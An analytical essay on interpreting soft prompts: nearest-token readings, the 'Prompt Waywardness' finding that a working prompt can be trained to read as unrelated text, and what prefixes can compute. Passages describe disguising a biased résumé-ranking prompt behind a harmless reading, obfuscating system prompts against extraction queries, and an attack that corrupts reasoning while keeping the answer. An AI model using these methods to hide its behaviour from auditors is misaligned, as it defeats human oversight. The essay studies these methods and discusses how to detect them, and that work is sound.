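The nearest words can show which answers a prompt favours, and perhaps the subject of its training examples, but they have not shown an instruction. For a prompt that sorts film reviews, finding "positive" and "negative" nearby would narrow down the task, but we still wouldn't know whether the model is judging the reviewer's opinion, the mood of the film or the tone of the writing. It would be more reliable to train the prompt several times from different random starts and trust only the words that appear repeatedly.

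### Do the nearest words work as a prompt?

Patel and colleagues' claim that the projected words lose all of the gain is in effect the result of a plug-in evaluation. Zhang and colleagues did not run one, but their GPT-OSS results come close. Unlike the other five models they studied, GPT-OSS had trained vectors that still pointed in almost the same direction as their initialization tokens, with a median cosine of 0.999, or an angle of less than three degrees. Its nearest-token text must therefore be almost the same as the random tokens it started from.

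Zhang and colleagues measured how much each prompt closed the gap, on mathematical problems, between the model's predictions and those of a version trained further by reinforcement learning. The starting tokens closed 2% of the gap and the trained vectors closed 86.8%. By this estimate, the nearest-word reading keeps about one fortieth of the soft prompt's effect. The vectors may also have changed in length, which cosine similarity ignores.

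The nearest tokens worked better in a vision experiment. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes prompts of one to three vectors, trained on ten example images per task, that help a model find objects in specialized images such as aerial photographs and pictures of damaged wood. The researchers replaced each trained vector with its nearest text token by cosine similarity and tested the model again. The model's average detection score across nine datasets, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 8.9 without a prompt, 13.1 with the soft prompt and 9.9 with the nearest tokens.

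The nearest tokens thus kept about 24% of the gain. The paper reports roughly 33%, but only for the six datasets on which the nearest tokens beat the model without a prompt. On two of those six, the advantage was less than one point, which the paper treats as a tie. On another dataset, the nearest tokens scored 2.5 points below the model without a prompt.

It is also unclear what produced the gain. All the vectors started as the token for a single space, and the paper reports that their nearest text tokens stayed close to this starting point. The replacements may have carried something the vectors had learned, or a few nearly empty tokens between the image and the question may help the model by themselves. Putting plain spaces in the same position would distinguish the two explanations. Even if the whole gain is real, most of the effect still disappeared, so the gain contradicts only the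 claim that the nearest words lose everything.

Evidence from Kielian and colleagues suggests that moving vectors closer to real words wouldn't be enough to make the projection work, so distance alone doesn't explain a low score. They took speech vectors made for one language model and converted them for another, using maps fitted to the two models' vocabularies. One kind of map produced vectors whose median cosine with the nearest token was between 0.42 and 0.63. Much of that range is typical of real words, but the second model still couldn't transcribe the speech. Conversely, Khashabi and colleagues trained prompts that solve a task while lying close to the words of an unrelated text.

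### Comparing the vectors with something else

Some researchers still use a lookup but change what they look up. *Concept Based Continuous Prompts for Interpretable Text Classification* (2024) argues that a list of the five nearest words is unorganized and includes function words that add nothing. Searching a larger vocabulary did not improve performance. The paper instead breaks the whole prompt down into a table of concepts and a table of weights, so each vector becomes a mixture of several concepts. These mixtures performed about as well as the original prompts on three datasets.

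Describing each vector as a weighted mixture of concepts avoids forcing it into a single word, but makes it easier to get a convincing result by accident. The paper proves that such a mixture always exists, so its existence can't show that a prompt means anything in particular. If the concept vectors span the embedding space, even a random vector is an exact mixture of them, and if there are also more concepts than dimensions, it has infinitely many such mixtures. The weights are informative only if another constraint, such as a limit on the number of concepts, leaves few ways to choose them.

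*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* also compares its learned vectors with image patches. A vision-language model converts each small patch of an image into a vector of the same length as a word embedding, so a program can search for the nearest patch as easily as for the nearest word. In one test, the researchers removed the object's name from the question, so only the soft prompt could indicate what the model should find. The nearest patches then showed the object itself, while the nearest text tokens remained close to the space from which the vectors had started, so a search of the vocabulary alone would have missed what these vectors had learned.

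When the question did name the object, the nearest patches no longer showed it. Replacing the trained vectors with these patches lowered the average score to 5.3, below the 8.9 the model reached with no prompt. On three datasets, the model stopped producing usable answers.

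## Can a soft prompt that works be made to read as any text?

In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi and colleagues tested how badly nearest-token projection could fail when deliberately made to fail. They picked a text unrelated to a task, then trained a soft prompt to solve the task while keeping the words of that text as its nearest tokens. On average, the prompts came close to meeting both goals and lost about 2% of their accuracy or less. One prompt makes the model grade film reviews on a five-point scale, but its nearest tokens spell out a line of C++ code that keeps a number within a given range.

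They call this waywardness and state it as a hypothesis. Let *p*\* be the best soft prompt of length *L* for a task, and let ℓ(*p*) be the loss of a prompt *p* on test examples. For every length, model and task, there is a small number Δ such that, whatever text *w* of *L* tokens we choose, some soft prompt *p̃* satisfies

$$\left|\ell(\tilde{p})-\ell(p^{*})\right|<\Delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{proj}(\tilde{p})=w$$

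The inequality means *p̃* works almost as well as the best prompt, and the equation means its nearest tokens are exactly the chosen text. The text can even contradict the task, so a prompt that makes the model correctly label reviews as positive or negative might read as an instruction to swap the two labels.

The hypothesis as stated is hard to refute because it doesn't specify how small Δ has to be, and Δ can be different for every length, model and task. The substantive claim therefore comes from the experiments, which measure how much accuracy a prompt loses when it has to read as some other text.

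### Training a prompt towards an unrelated text

Ordinary prompt tuning minimizes only the loss on the task. Khashabi and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the chosen text:

$$\ell'(p)=\ell(p)+\gamma\cdot\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert p_i-e_{w_i}\rVert^{2}$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the *i*-th vector of the prompt, the *e* term is the embedding of the *i*-th token of the chosen text, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. If γ is zero, this is ordinary prompt tuning. If γ is very large, the vectors stay very close to the embeddings of the text, and the prompt does the task poorly.

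They found that 0.01 was a reasonable compromise for every task and text. At that setting, vectors at an average squared distance of 10 from their tokens receive a penalty of 0.1, which is about how much the task loss rises when the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.90 to 0.81.

The main experiment used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and five classification tasks. Of the 62 target texts, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. The researchers trained a prompt with each of three random seeds for every combination of task and text, 930 in all. They compared these with prompts of the same length trained without the penalty. Every run started from the embeddings of the target text and took 2,000 steps.

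| Task | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Word overlap with target text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: is a film review positive or negative? | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| SST-5: which of five grades does a review give? | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| AG News: which of four topics is a story about? | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subj: is a sentence subjective or objective? | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
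| TREC: which of six types of answer does a question need? | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

Word overlap is an F1 score that combines the share of the projected words that occur in the target text with the share of the target's words that occur in the projection, ignoring punctuation, articles and grammatical endings. One wrong word in a 19-word sentence gives an overlap of 94.7%, so at 98%, most prompts probably reproduced their text exactly. The 86% for TREC corresponds to about one wrong word in seven, and Khashabi and colleagues suggest that good prompts for this task are harder to learn.

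Averaged over the five tasks, prompts lost 2.2% of their accuracy when they had to read as instructions for other tasks, and 0.6% when they had to read as random sentences. Perhaps an instruction pushes the model towards some other behaviour, which the prompt then has to counteract. However, the prompts trained towards instructions also matched their texts slightly better on four of the five tasks, and the closer match may itself have lowered accuracy.

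Short prompts were much harder to disguise. On AG News, four-token prompts that kept their accuracy had an overlap below 60%. With 14 or more tokens, the overlap was close to 100% with little loss of accuracy. This is evidence against the hypothesis holding at every length, unless Δ can be large for short prompts. Khashabi and colleagues think very short prompts have too little capacity. With more vectors, each one probably needs to move less to produce the same total effect.

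Making a soft prompt read as a chosen text reduced accuracy less in larger models. The researchers repeated the SST-2 experiment with four sizes of GPT-2, choosing γ from three values so that the overlap stayed above 98%. Accuracy fell by 1.2% in the smallest model, which has 124 million parameters, and by 0.2% in the largest, which has 1.5 billion.

Khashabi and colleagues also tested whether a prompt works better if it reads as a correct description of its task. They wrote five true definitions for each task and trained prompts towards them. These prompts lost 1.6% of their accuracy on average, compared with 1.4% for prompts trained towards irrelevant texts. They take this as further evidence that "continuous prompts don't relate to the task being solved".

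That conclusion is too strong. Prompts with irrelevant readings were already within about 1.4% of the best ones, so a true definition could improve on them only slightly. The average also depends heavily on Subj, where the performance drop with true definitions was 4.1%. On the other four tasks together, the drop was 0.95% with true definitions and 1.4% with irrelevant texts. With only five definitions per task, neither comparison is very reliable.

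GPT-2 may also have been unable to use the definitions, just as it failed to follow the written instructions that Li and Liang tried. If the definition itself doesn't help the model, there is no reason to expect vectors near it to have an advantage.

### Why so many prompts share one reading

Nearest-token projection divides the embedding space into regions, one for each token, and gives every point in a region the same reading. Khashabi and colleagues prove that each region contains infinitely many points. Suppose the closest other token to "film" is at distance *r*. Any point less than *r*/2 from "film" is more than *r*/2 from every other token, because those tokens are all at least *r* from "film". These points therefore all project to "film", and they fill a ball with as many dimensions as the space itself.

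The proof needs a true distance, which must satisfy the triangle inequality. The paper uses the dot product for its own projections, but the dot product is not a distance and can leave a token with no region of its own. For example, if three tokens have the embeddings (−3, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 0), the token at (1, 0) never has a higher dot product than both of the others. The high overlaps suggest that this was rarely a problem for the texts in the experiment.

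There are infinitely many soft prompts but only finitely many texts of any given length, so any method that turns prompts into texts of limited length must give some text to infinitely many prompts. This alone does not make the reading unfaithful, because even a perfect method would group prompts that have the same effect under one text. Nearest-token projection fails if prompts that project to the same text have different effects.

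A two-dimensional example shows how that can happen. Suppose a model has two tokens, "cat" at (0, 0) and "dog" at (4, 0), and receives a single prompt vector (*a*, *b*). By straight-line distance, the nearest token depends only on *a*. It is "cat" if *a* is below 2 and "dog" if *a* is above 2. Suppose also that the model's answer depends only on *b*, with

$$P(\text{positive})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-b}}$$

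The vectors (0, 3) and (0, −3) both read as "cat", but the probability of "positive" is 95% with one and 5% with the other. The vector (4, 3) reads as "dog" but has exactly the same effect as (0, 3).

Penalized training works in this model. If the correct answer is always "positive", the target text is "cat" and γ is 0.01, the loss is lowest at about (0, 2.8), where the correct answer has a probability of 0.94. If the target is "dog", training ends at about (4, 2.8), with the same probability. Raising γ to 0.1 moves the "cat" vector to about (0, 1.2) and lowers the probability to 0.76, so a stronger penalty reduces accuracy here as it did in GPT-2.

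Real embeddings don't separate neatly into one coordinate for the word and another for the effect. But learned vectors can rely on directions in which words differ little, as the speech vectors of Kielian and colleagues did. A real prompt also has far more than two dimensions. Each vector in GPT-2 Large has 1,280 numbers, so training can adjust 17,920 numbers in a 14-token prompt without changing the text it reads as, as long as each vector stays inside its region.

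Khashabi and colleagues attribute the large effects of such small movements to the depth of the model. A deep network can turn slight differences in its input into large differences in its output, and a soft prompt passes through every layer. They cite their results on model size as evidence. However, the larger versions of GPT-2 are wider as well as deeper, so those results can't show that depth is responsible.

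The region argument has had a more direct test in models that connect text with images. In *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025) trained new word embeddings to stand for 40 visual concepts in one model that generates images, one that finds objects in them and one that classifies them. Each embedding started as a copy of an ordinary word's embedding, called its anchor. If a training step took it beyond a set distance from the anchor, the program moved it back to that distance.

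The limit was 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 times the distance from the anchor to the nearest other word. With ten anchors for each concept, this made 4,800 embeddings. A vector within the 0.5 limit is inside the ball from the proof, so its nearest word by straight-line distance must be the anchor. Performance had already levelled off at that limit. Vectors anchored to unrelated words did about as well as those anchored to the concept's name. For example, one vector whose nearest word was "cat" made the image generator draw a vase.

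But most points near a word probably still behave like the word. When Trabucco and colleagues converted embeddings from one model to another, random points near a word kept their function about as well as the word itself did, while trained vectors usually lost much of theirs. Training seems to find exceptional points. The researchers compare these points to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image chosen to make a classifier get it wrong.

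These models use text to generate or recognize images, so the findings may not carry over fully to models that generate text. *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025) describes a related attack on language models. The attack shifts the embeddings of the words in a question to make the model reason wrongly but still give the correct final answer. The shifts are small enough that each embedding still maps to the same token.

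### Do ordinary soft prompts mislead?

Khashabi and colleagues showed that misleading prompts exist and are easy to train, but not that ordinary prompt tuning produces them. In their experiment, every prompt already read as its target text before training began, and the training penalty favored misleading readings. Later papers don't always distinguish between misleading prompts being possible and ordinary tuning producing them. Kongsomjit and colleagues, for example, cite the work to support their general conclusion about nearest-token readings.

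Training with γ at zero is closer to normal practice, because it removes the penalty and keeps only the unusual starting point. On SST-2 and AG News, the overlap rose as γ increased from zero, so the prompts lost some words of the starting text without the penalty. But starting tokens can also stay nearest without a penalty, as most did in the models Zhang and colleagues studied.

An ordinary soft prompt can therefore also have a reading unrelated to its task, but that reading will usually be a jumble, since people tend to initialize prompts from random common tokens. A jumble is uninformative, but it is much less likely to deceive anyone than a fluent description of the wrong task.

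Each task in the experiment also had only two to six possible answers, and it may be easier to hide a preference for the correct one of two words than a long, detailed instruction. Model size may matter too, since gpt-oss-20b has about 27 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Large. The trend with model size suggests that hiding would be easier in larger models, but it comes from four versions of GPT-2 on a single task.

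Some words related to the task appeared despite the penalty. In Khashabi and colleagues' examples, a prompt for grading film reviews was supposed to read as a sentence ending in "passive sheep", but in one version "terrible" replaced "sheep". "Terrible", a natural answer word for the worst reviews, also appeared in the middle of the C++ code in another prompt for the same task. On AG News, "Category" replaced "and" in an instruction about combining two facts. These words fit Lester and colleagues' finding that answer words can appear near prompts that started from random numbers.

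Other intruding words are harder to connect with the task. In another version of the sheep sentence, "GoPro", a camera brand, replaced "sheep", and one prompt for AG News gained "Messi". The footballer's name might be a topic word, since sport is one of the four categories, but such connections are easy to find afterwards. A better test would collect all the mismatched words from the 930 prompts and check whether each task's answer words appear more often in its own prompts than in other tasks' prompts.

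A reading that seems unrelated to the task could also be faithful. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) describes ordinary text prompts that have nothing to do with a task but substantially raise a model's accuracy on it. The paper's search procedure, which has no access to the model's internal states, found such prompts for models of different families and sizes, on tests of mathematics, reasoning about stories and factual knowledge. The text of these prompts is exactly what the model received, but a person reading it couldn't tell what it was for.

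If a soft prompt projects to an irrelevant sentence, that sentence might still account for the prompt's effect. Trying the sentence as a prompt would show whether it does. For the wayward prompts, the text apparently doesn't account for the effect, since Khashabi and colleagues report that a penalty strong enough to hold the vectors at the target text leads to poor accuracy. The effect must come mainly from the small differences between the vectors and the text's embeddings, which the projection discards.

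This is a problem with one way of reading a soft prompt. Khashabi and colleagues leave open whether another method could describe soft prompts faithfully in words, or whether no description in human language can. Their proofs do not settle the question because they concern how many prompts share a reading, not whether those prompts behave alike.

### Hiding what a prompt does

The paper includes a scenario in which someone exploits waywardness. A company sells a soft prompt that is supposed to rank résumés by applicants' qualifications and merits, but the prompt disadvantages a minority group, whether or not the company intended this. To reassure customers, the company shows them the prompt's nearest tokens, which form a harmless description of the task.

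A dishonest company could use the experiment's method to try this, training on biased rankings and penalizing distance from the harmless description. It would probably take little compute, since each run in the experiment took about six minutes on GPT-2 Large. But the researchers didn't train such a prompt, and ranking résumés is more complicated than choosing between a few labels.

A customer with access to the vectors could also detect the deception. If the prompt really consisted of the words in the description, its vectors would equal the embeddings of those words, which a program can check almost instantly. The customer could also run a plug-in evaluation by entering the description as text and comparing the resulting ranking with the soft prompt's. Either check could show that the description was incomplete, but to reveal the bias directly, the customer would need to compare the rankings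 of similar applicants from different groups.

Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, used the illegibility of soft prompts to protect system prompts, the hidden instructions that many companies place before a user's messages to direct a chatbot. People have extracted system prompts from thousands of commercial tools by asking the model in the right way. The researchers replaced the system prompt with a soft prompt, starting from random tokens and training the vectors until the model's answers resembled those it gave with the original instruction. They did not push the vectors towards any particular text, so the soft prompt reads as nonsense rather than as falsely reassuring text.

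They tested this on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, using instructions such as "Reply with a pirate accent." On TruthfulQA questions, they used BLEU to compare the model's answers with those it gave under the original instructions. The average score was 18.1 with no system prompt and 40.3 with the soft prompts. Two sets of answers given under the same original instructions scored only 37.1 against each other, because the model chooses its words partly at random.

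Pape and colleagues recorded the best value each measure reached at any point in training, which favours the soft prompts, so their results don't mean that the soft prompts were better than the originals. The method also worked on a longer system prompt leaked from a real chatbot, raising the score from 28.1 to 40.4.

An obfuscated hard prompt was less secure. The researchers searched for a string of tokens that would have the same effect as the pirate instruction, and found one that was mostly nonsense but included "Speak pirate tone". They could make the strings less readable, but the model's answers then matched the original answers less closely.

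To recover the original instructions from the soft prompts, the researchers first tried 105 queries designed to make a model reveal its system prompt. An average of 15.5 queries produced the exact wording of the original pirate instruction when the model was given that instruction, and none did when it was given the soft prompt. This is less impressive than it looks, because the model with the soft prompt had never received the wording and so could not copy it. It could have revealed the instruction in different words without counting as a match. The researchers also reviewed the answers by hand and tried a looser threshold, which flagged only one answer, because it contained the word "poetic".

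Nearest-token projection was no more successful. Most of the nearest tokens were still the random ones the vectors had started from, although a relevant word such as "summary" occasionally appeared. On a measure of semantic similarity, the projected text was no closer to the original instruction than random text. Training ran for at most ten rounds on each of three stretches of the answer, which may have been too few for the vectors to move far.

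The most successful attack searched for readable text that would make the model behave as it did with the soft prompt. It recovered phrases such as "pirate accent" and "southern accent", surrounded by irrelevant words. Pape and colleagues consider this attack unrealistic because it requires access to both the model and the vectors. But obfuscation must preserve the original prompt's behaviour, so it can't remove the evidence that such a search uses. Even an ordinary user could guess the instruction after a few answers in pirate dialect, though a complicated set of business rules would be harder to infer.

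Obfuscation also hides a prompt from auditors and customers, who would have to judge it by the model's behaviour. Many companies can't use it yet, because they reach models through a provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose interface accepts system prompts only as text. *Just Ask* (2026) gives this reason for not testing ProxyPrompt, a similar defence that trains a replacement for the system prompt in the embedding space. The best text-only defence in *Just Ask*, a warning that covered all the known types of attack, reduced extraction by 18.4%.

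## What does a soft prompt do inside the model that a written instruction does not?

A soft prompt and a written instruction both enter the model as vectors placed before the user's text, and later positions attend to both. Any general limit on what such vectors can do therefore applies to both. Unlike the vectors of a written instruction, those of a soft prompt need not be the embeddings of any tokens.

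### One attention layer

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, calculated how a trained prefix changes the output of a single attention layer. In such a layer, the model computes a score *s*ᵢⱼ for each pair of positions, and softmax turns the scores for position *i* into shares of attention *a*ᵢⱼ that add up to one. Each position also has a value vector *v*ⱼ, which is its input vector multiplied by a fixed matrix. The layer's output at position *i* is the average of the value vectors, weighted by the shares:

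$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{r}e^{s_{ir}}},\qquad t_i=\sum_{j}a_{ij}\,v_j$$

Now put one prompt vector in front of the text, at position 0. The scores among the other positions stay the same, because each depends only on the two vectors at those positions. The only change is an extra term in the denominator. If αᵢ is the share of attention that position *i* now gives to the prompt, the new shares and the new output are

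$$a'_{ij}=(1-\alpha_i)\,a_{ij},\qquad t'_i=\alpha_i\,v_0+(1-\alpha_i)\,t_i$$

Suppose a position gave 60% of its attention to "not", 30% to "good" and 10% to "film". If the prompt takes half of the attention, the three words keep 30%, 15% and 5%. "Not" still gets twice as much attention as "good", and no prompt can change that ratio. But the prompt can add its own value vector to the output. That vector is the same for every position and input, though the amount added varies.

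A prompt of several vectors adds a mixture of their value vectors, so it can push the output in as many independent directions as it has vectors. But the prefixes that Petrov and colleagues trained pushed it in nearly the same direction for every input, because the model divided its attention among the prefix vectors in nearly the same proportions each time. They suspect that attracting attention and supplying a useful value place competing demands on each vector.

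The same equations hold if position 0 contains an ordinary word. But a word's value vector and its tendency to attract attention are fixed, while training can adjust both for a soft prompt. Petrov and colleagues show how much this could matter with an example in which the question and the answer are each one token from a vocabulary of *V* tokens. There are *V* to the power *V* possible rules for matching answers to questions, which is ten billion if *V* is 10. In that case, one real token in front of the question can select at most ten of those rules, but one soft prompt vector of ten numbers can specify any of them, because its first number can encode the answer to the first question, its second number the answer to the second, and so on.

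That proof uses a transformer with weights they set by hand to look up the right number. They also tested a real model, Meta's LLaMA-7B. Putting each of its 32,000 tokens in the first position produced 24,426 different continuations. Training the vector in that position instead produced 46,812 different continuations of ten tokens, and they didn't try to find them all. A learned vector can therefore produce text that no single token would, though this doesn't show how many of the extra continuations are useful.

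### Selecting a skill and learning one

If a prompt can't change what the input tokens attend to, it should have trouble teaching a model anything that requires new patterns of attention. Petrov and colleagues tested this on very small models. They trained one with a single layer and a single attention head to sort ten digits into ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. When they trained all its weights further to sort in descending order, it reached 85%. When they trained a one-vector prefix for that task instead, accuracy was 0%. The original model attended to the smallest digits first, and the prefix couldn't reverse that order.

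Prefixes worked much better when the model already had the skill. Another one-layer model had learned four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. Its input didn't indicate which task to do, so it did each about a quarter of the time. A single trained prefix vector made it do the chosen task with 90% to 98% accuracy. The layer seems to have prepared all four answers at once, and the added value vector biased the next step of the computation towards one of them.

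A prefix could also combine skills. In a 40-layer model that had learned the same four tasks, a prefix reached 93% accuracy on a task the model had never seen, sorting the digits and then adding one to each. But it reached 1% on a task that required counting how often each digit occurred. A shortage of trainable parameters doesn't explain this failure, because in a four-layer model LoRA learned the counting task with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of trainable parameters scored 0%.

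The equations for one layer don't fully explain failures in deeper models. They rule out a change in relative attention only where the prompt hasn't altered the input tokens' vectors, as in the first layer. The first layer's output includes the prompt's value vector, and the second layer computes its attention scores from that output. For two attention layers with nothing between them, Petrov and colleagues show that the new score for a pair of tokens contains the old score, scaled down, plus terms that each involve at most one of the two tokens. A prompt could therefore make every position attend more to large digits, but it couldn't directly change which pairs of tokens match, whereas fine-tuning can do both. This calculation leaves out the nonlinear steps between attention layers in real models.

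Petrov and colleagues concluded in 2023 that prompts and prefixes "cannot learn novel tasks that require new attention patterns". In the version of the paper included in the doctoral thesis *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), Petrov writes more cautiously that they may be unable to. The caution seems right, because the experiments used toy models with only a few skills. A large language model has so many skills that a task which looks new to us may only require a new combination of them.

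### Prompts that can compute anything

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, seem to prove the opposite of their earlier paper. They show that a single attention head, with suitable fixed weights, can approximate any continuous function to any desired precision if it receives the right prefix. The input here is a vector *x* of length one. The prefix stores a set of reference points *p*ₖ, also of length one, together with the value of the target function *f* at each of them. Attention then computes

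$$h(x)=\frac{\sum_k e^{\lambda\, x\cdot p_k}\,f(p_k)}{\sum_k e^{\lambda\, x\cdot p_k}}$$

Reference points close to *x* have a large dot product with it and so receive the most weight. This is like estimating the temperature in a village from the nearest weather stations. More reference points allow a more precise estimate, and a larger λ gives less weight to distant ones.

The two results are compatible because the input attends to the prefix, which contains a table of answers, and never has to attend to other input tokens in a new way. For functions of a whole sequence, the construction needs more layers, and Petrov gives a version with three.

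We can infer little from this about what soft prompts do in existing models. The fixed weights have a special form, and Petrov thinks training on real data is highly unlikely to produce the construction for sequences. The prefixes may also have to be extremely long. In the smallest case the proof covers, where inputs are nine numbers, halving the permitted error multiplies the proven upper bound on prefix length by 2 to the power 378, or roughly 10 to the power 114. A much shorter prefix might be enough, since nobody has shown that the bound is tight.

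The requirement for special weights may be less strict than it looks. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves a similar result for a single attention layer with random, untrained weights. The soft prompt for each target function is calculated by solving systems of linear equations. There is a trade-off between the length of the prompt, the magnitude of its vectors and the number of dimensions. Very large vectors could be a problem in practice, because most language models rescale their internal vectors. Petrov names this as a limit of the earlier proofs too.

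In all these constructions, the prompt stores a list of numerical values, which is very different from a sentence in vector form. Text might still be able to do the same job. Petrov and colleagues argue that several ordinary tokens could together encode one soft vector, with more tokens needed for greater precision. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that a single transformer of fixed size exists that can carry out any computation a computer can, given the right prompt. Such a prompt would be more like a program or a code than an instruction anyone would write. The theory therefore suggests that vectors can express some functions in far fewer positions than text, but it doesn't identify a function that vectors can express and text in principle can't.

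### More evidence than six tokens can carry

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this advantage in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025). They trained two small networks to predict coin flips, a task for which they could calculate the best possible predictions. One was a transformer with a single attention layer, and the other was an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a sequence one step at a time. Each training sequence came from a coin with its own bias, and all biases were equally likely.

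A network trained this way should learn to treat the flips it has seen as evidence about the coin. After *k* heads in *n* flips, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). On this view, a prompt is extra evidence the network receives before the real sequence begins. Genewein and colleagues looked for a six-position prompt that would prepare the network for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time.

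Six ordinary flips can't set the ideal predictor firmly at 20% heads. One head and five tails would bring its estimate to 2/8, or 25%, and six tails would bring it to 12.5%. After so few flips, a few heads in the real sequence would also pull the estimate well away from 20%. A prompt of 98 flips with 19 heads would put the estimate at exactly 20%, and later flips would change it little. The researchers tested all 64 possible prompts of six flips, and none gave the best possible performance. A soft prompt of six trained vectors did so in both networks. Accuracy fell only slightly on sequences four times as long as those used to train the prompt.

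Genewein and colleagues also trained two kinds of prompt that weren't limited to actual tokens but still didn't reach the best performance. One kind used mixtures of the heads and tails tokens, and the other could put any two numbers in place of the usual code for a flip. Both had to pass through the network's embedding step, which confined them to a plane in a 128-dimensional space. The successful prompts could use all 128 dimensions, including directions in which heads and tails don't differ.

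This probably exaggerates the advantage in language models. With two tokens and 128 dimensions, the tokens leave most directions unused. A language model usually has many more tokens than dimensions, as Genewein and colleagues point out, so its tokens may leave no direction completely unused. However, Kielian and colleagues showed with their speech vectors that a model can respond to directions in which tokens vary little.

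Even soft prompts failed when the network had to keep two possibilities open. Each sequence now came from one of two coins, which landed heads 20% and 80% of the time, and the network had to work out which one it was seeing. Three heads and three tails would suggest a fair coin, but neither coin was fair. More evidence normally narrows a prediction towards one coin, and the original training didn't favour these two biases over all those in between. The soft prompt improved the predictions but didn't make them optimal, even when lengthened to 25 vectors. Fine-tuning all the weights did make them optimal, as did LoRA in the transformer.

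Treating a prompt as evidence doesn't explain everything the soft prompts did. They also made an untrained transformer predict coins of unknown bias almost as well as the ideal predictor. An untrained network has no knowledge of coins for evidence to act on, so the prompt must have exploited the arithmetic of the layers directly, which none of the token prompts managed to do. The effect faded quickly on sequences longer than those used to train the prompt, and it barely appeared in the untrained LSTM.

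### Replacing an expert with 256 vectors

The strongest results in full-sized language models come from Zhang and colleagues. They paired each model before reinforcement learning (the student) with the same model afterwards (the teacher). They collected the teacher's answers to questions in its field, normally keeping only the correct ones, and trained a soft prompt of 256 vectors to make the student more likely to write those answers. They then measured how much of the teacher's improvement in test scores the prompt recovered.

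In 22 of 23 settings, covering mathematics, programming and multi-step tasks for AI agents, the prompt recovered at least 90%. In 15 of them, the student matched or beat its teacher. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, one student solved 24.9% of the problems without the soft prompt and 45.7% with it, while its teacher solved 44.1%. The lowest recovery was 88%, for a programming model whose original training data were not public.

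Some of the exact percentages are unreliable. The highest, 200%, comes from a test of 89 tasks with three attempts at each. The student succeeded in 116 attempts, the teacher in 123 and the student with the prompt in 130, so the teacher beat the unprompted student by only seven. Zhang and colleagues also chose the best version of each prompt by its score on the test itself, which favours the prompts. In one setting the prompted student received the teacher's predictions of where the software bugs were. These problems can't explain gains as large as 20 points, though.

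The results fit Petrov and colleagues' view that prompts mostly bring out skills a model already has. If so, reinforcement learning had largely changed how these models used those skills, and a prompt could make the same change without altering the weights. A comparison with LoRA also supports this view. On one mathematics model, the soft prompt recovered 96.1% of the gain, and LoRA recovered 95.7% with about 10% more trainable parameters. LoRA had been far ahead on the counting task, which needed a new skill.

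The prompts could also be much shorter. On the same mathematics model, two vectors recovered 51% of the gain, whereas two tokens of text are enough for little more than a phrase like "Check everything". Eight vectors recovered 74% and 32 recovered 90%.

### How close the prompt brings the student to its teacher

To find out what had changed, Zhang and colleagues studied in detail one mathematics prompt for a student based on gpt-oss-20b. They used 100 competition problems that were not used in training. The student, the teacher and the student with the prompt each answered every problem twice. The researchers then ran all the models on the same written answers and compared their next-token predictions at every point.

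They measured the difference between two sets of predictions by Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If *T*(*v*) is the probability that the teacher gives to token *v* and *A*(*v*) is the probability from another model, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T\,\|\,A)=\sum_{v}T(v)\,\ln\frac{T(v)}{A(v)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities. Suppose only "But" and "So" can come next. The teacher gives them 60% and 40%, and the student gives them 20% and 80%. The divergence is 0.6 × ln 3 + 0.4 × ln 0.5, or about 0.38. If a prompt moves the student to 50% each, the divergence falls to about 0.02.

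The share of the gap that the prompt closes is

$$G=1-\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T\,\|\,\text{student with prompt})}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T\,\|\,\text{student})}$$

In the example, *G* is about 95%, although the probability of "But" has risen only from 20% to 50%, three quarters of the way to 60%. For small differences in probability, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference, so *G* can be high while the probabilities still differ noticeably.

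The real soft prompt reduced the average divergence on the teacher's answers from 0.225 to 0.030, closing 86.8% of the gap. It closed 86.5% on answers the student wrote, with or without the prompt, so the result doesn't depend on whose answers the models were processing.

The prompt most often raised the probability of the question mark, "But" and "Check", and most often lowered that of paragraph breaks, "So" and "Thus". The student tended to state a result and continue without the prompt, which made it more likely to question or check the result first, as the teacher did.

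Zhang and colleagues then tried to get the same effect by putting each of three written instructions in the same position. The first was to take each intermediate result and "question it and check it before moving on". The second was longer and also included requests for a second method and for unusual cases. The third was a neutral instruction to read the problem carefully and answer it. They also tried the model's built-in setting for more reasoning effort.

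| What the student received | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| The 256 trained vectors | 86.8% |
| The vectors' untrained starting values | 2% |
| Instruction to question and check each result | 2.1% |
| Longer instruction to verify the work | 1.6% |
| Neutral instruction | 1.1% |
| Higher reasoning effort | 0.0% |

The instruction to check did no better than the random starting values, and only one percentage point better than the neutral instruction. The student apparently made almost no use of the instruction's content. Perhaps it had never learned to adjust its reasoning when asked, much as GPT-2 couldn't follow the instructions Li and Liang gave it. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether the instruction made "But" and "Check" more likely, or whether it helped the student solve more problems, which it could have done without making the student write like its teacher.

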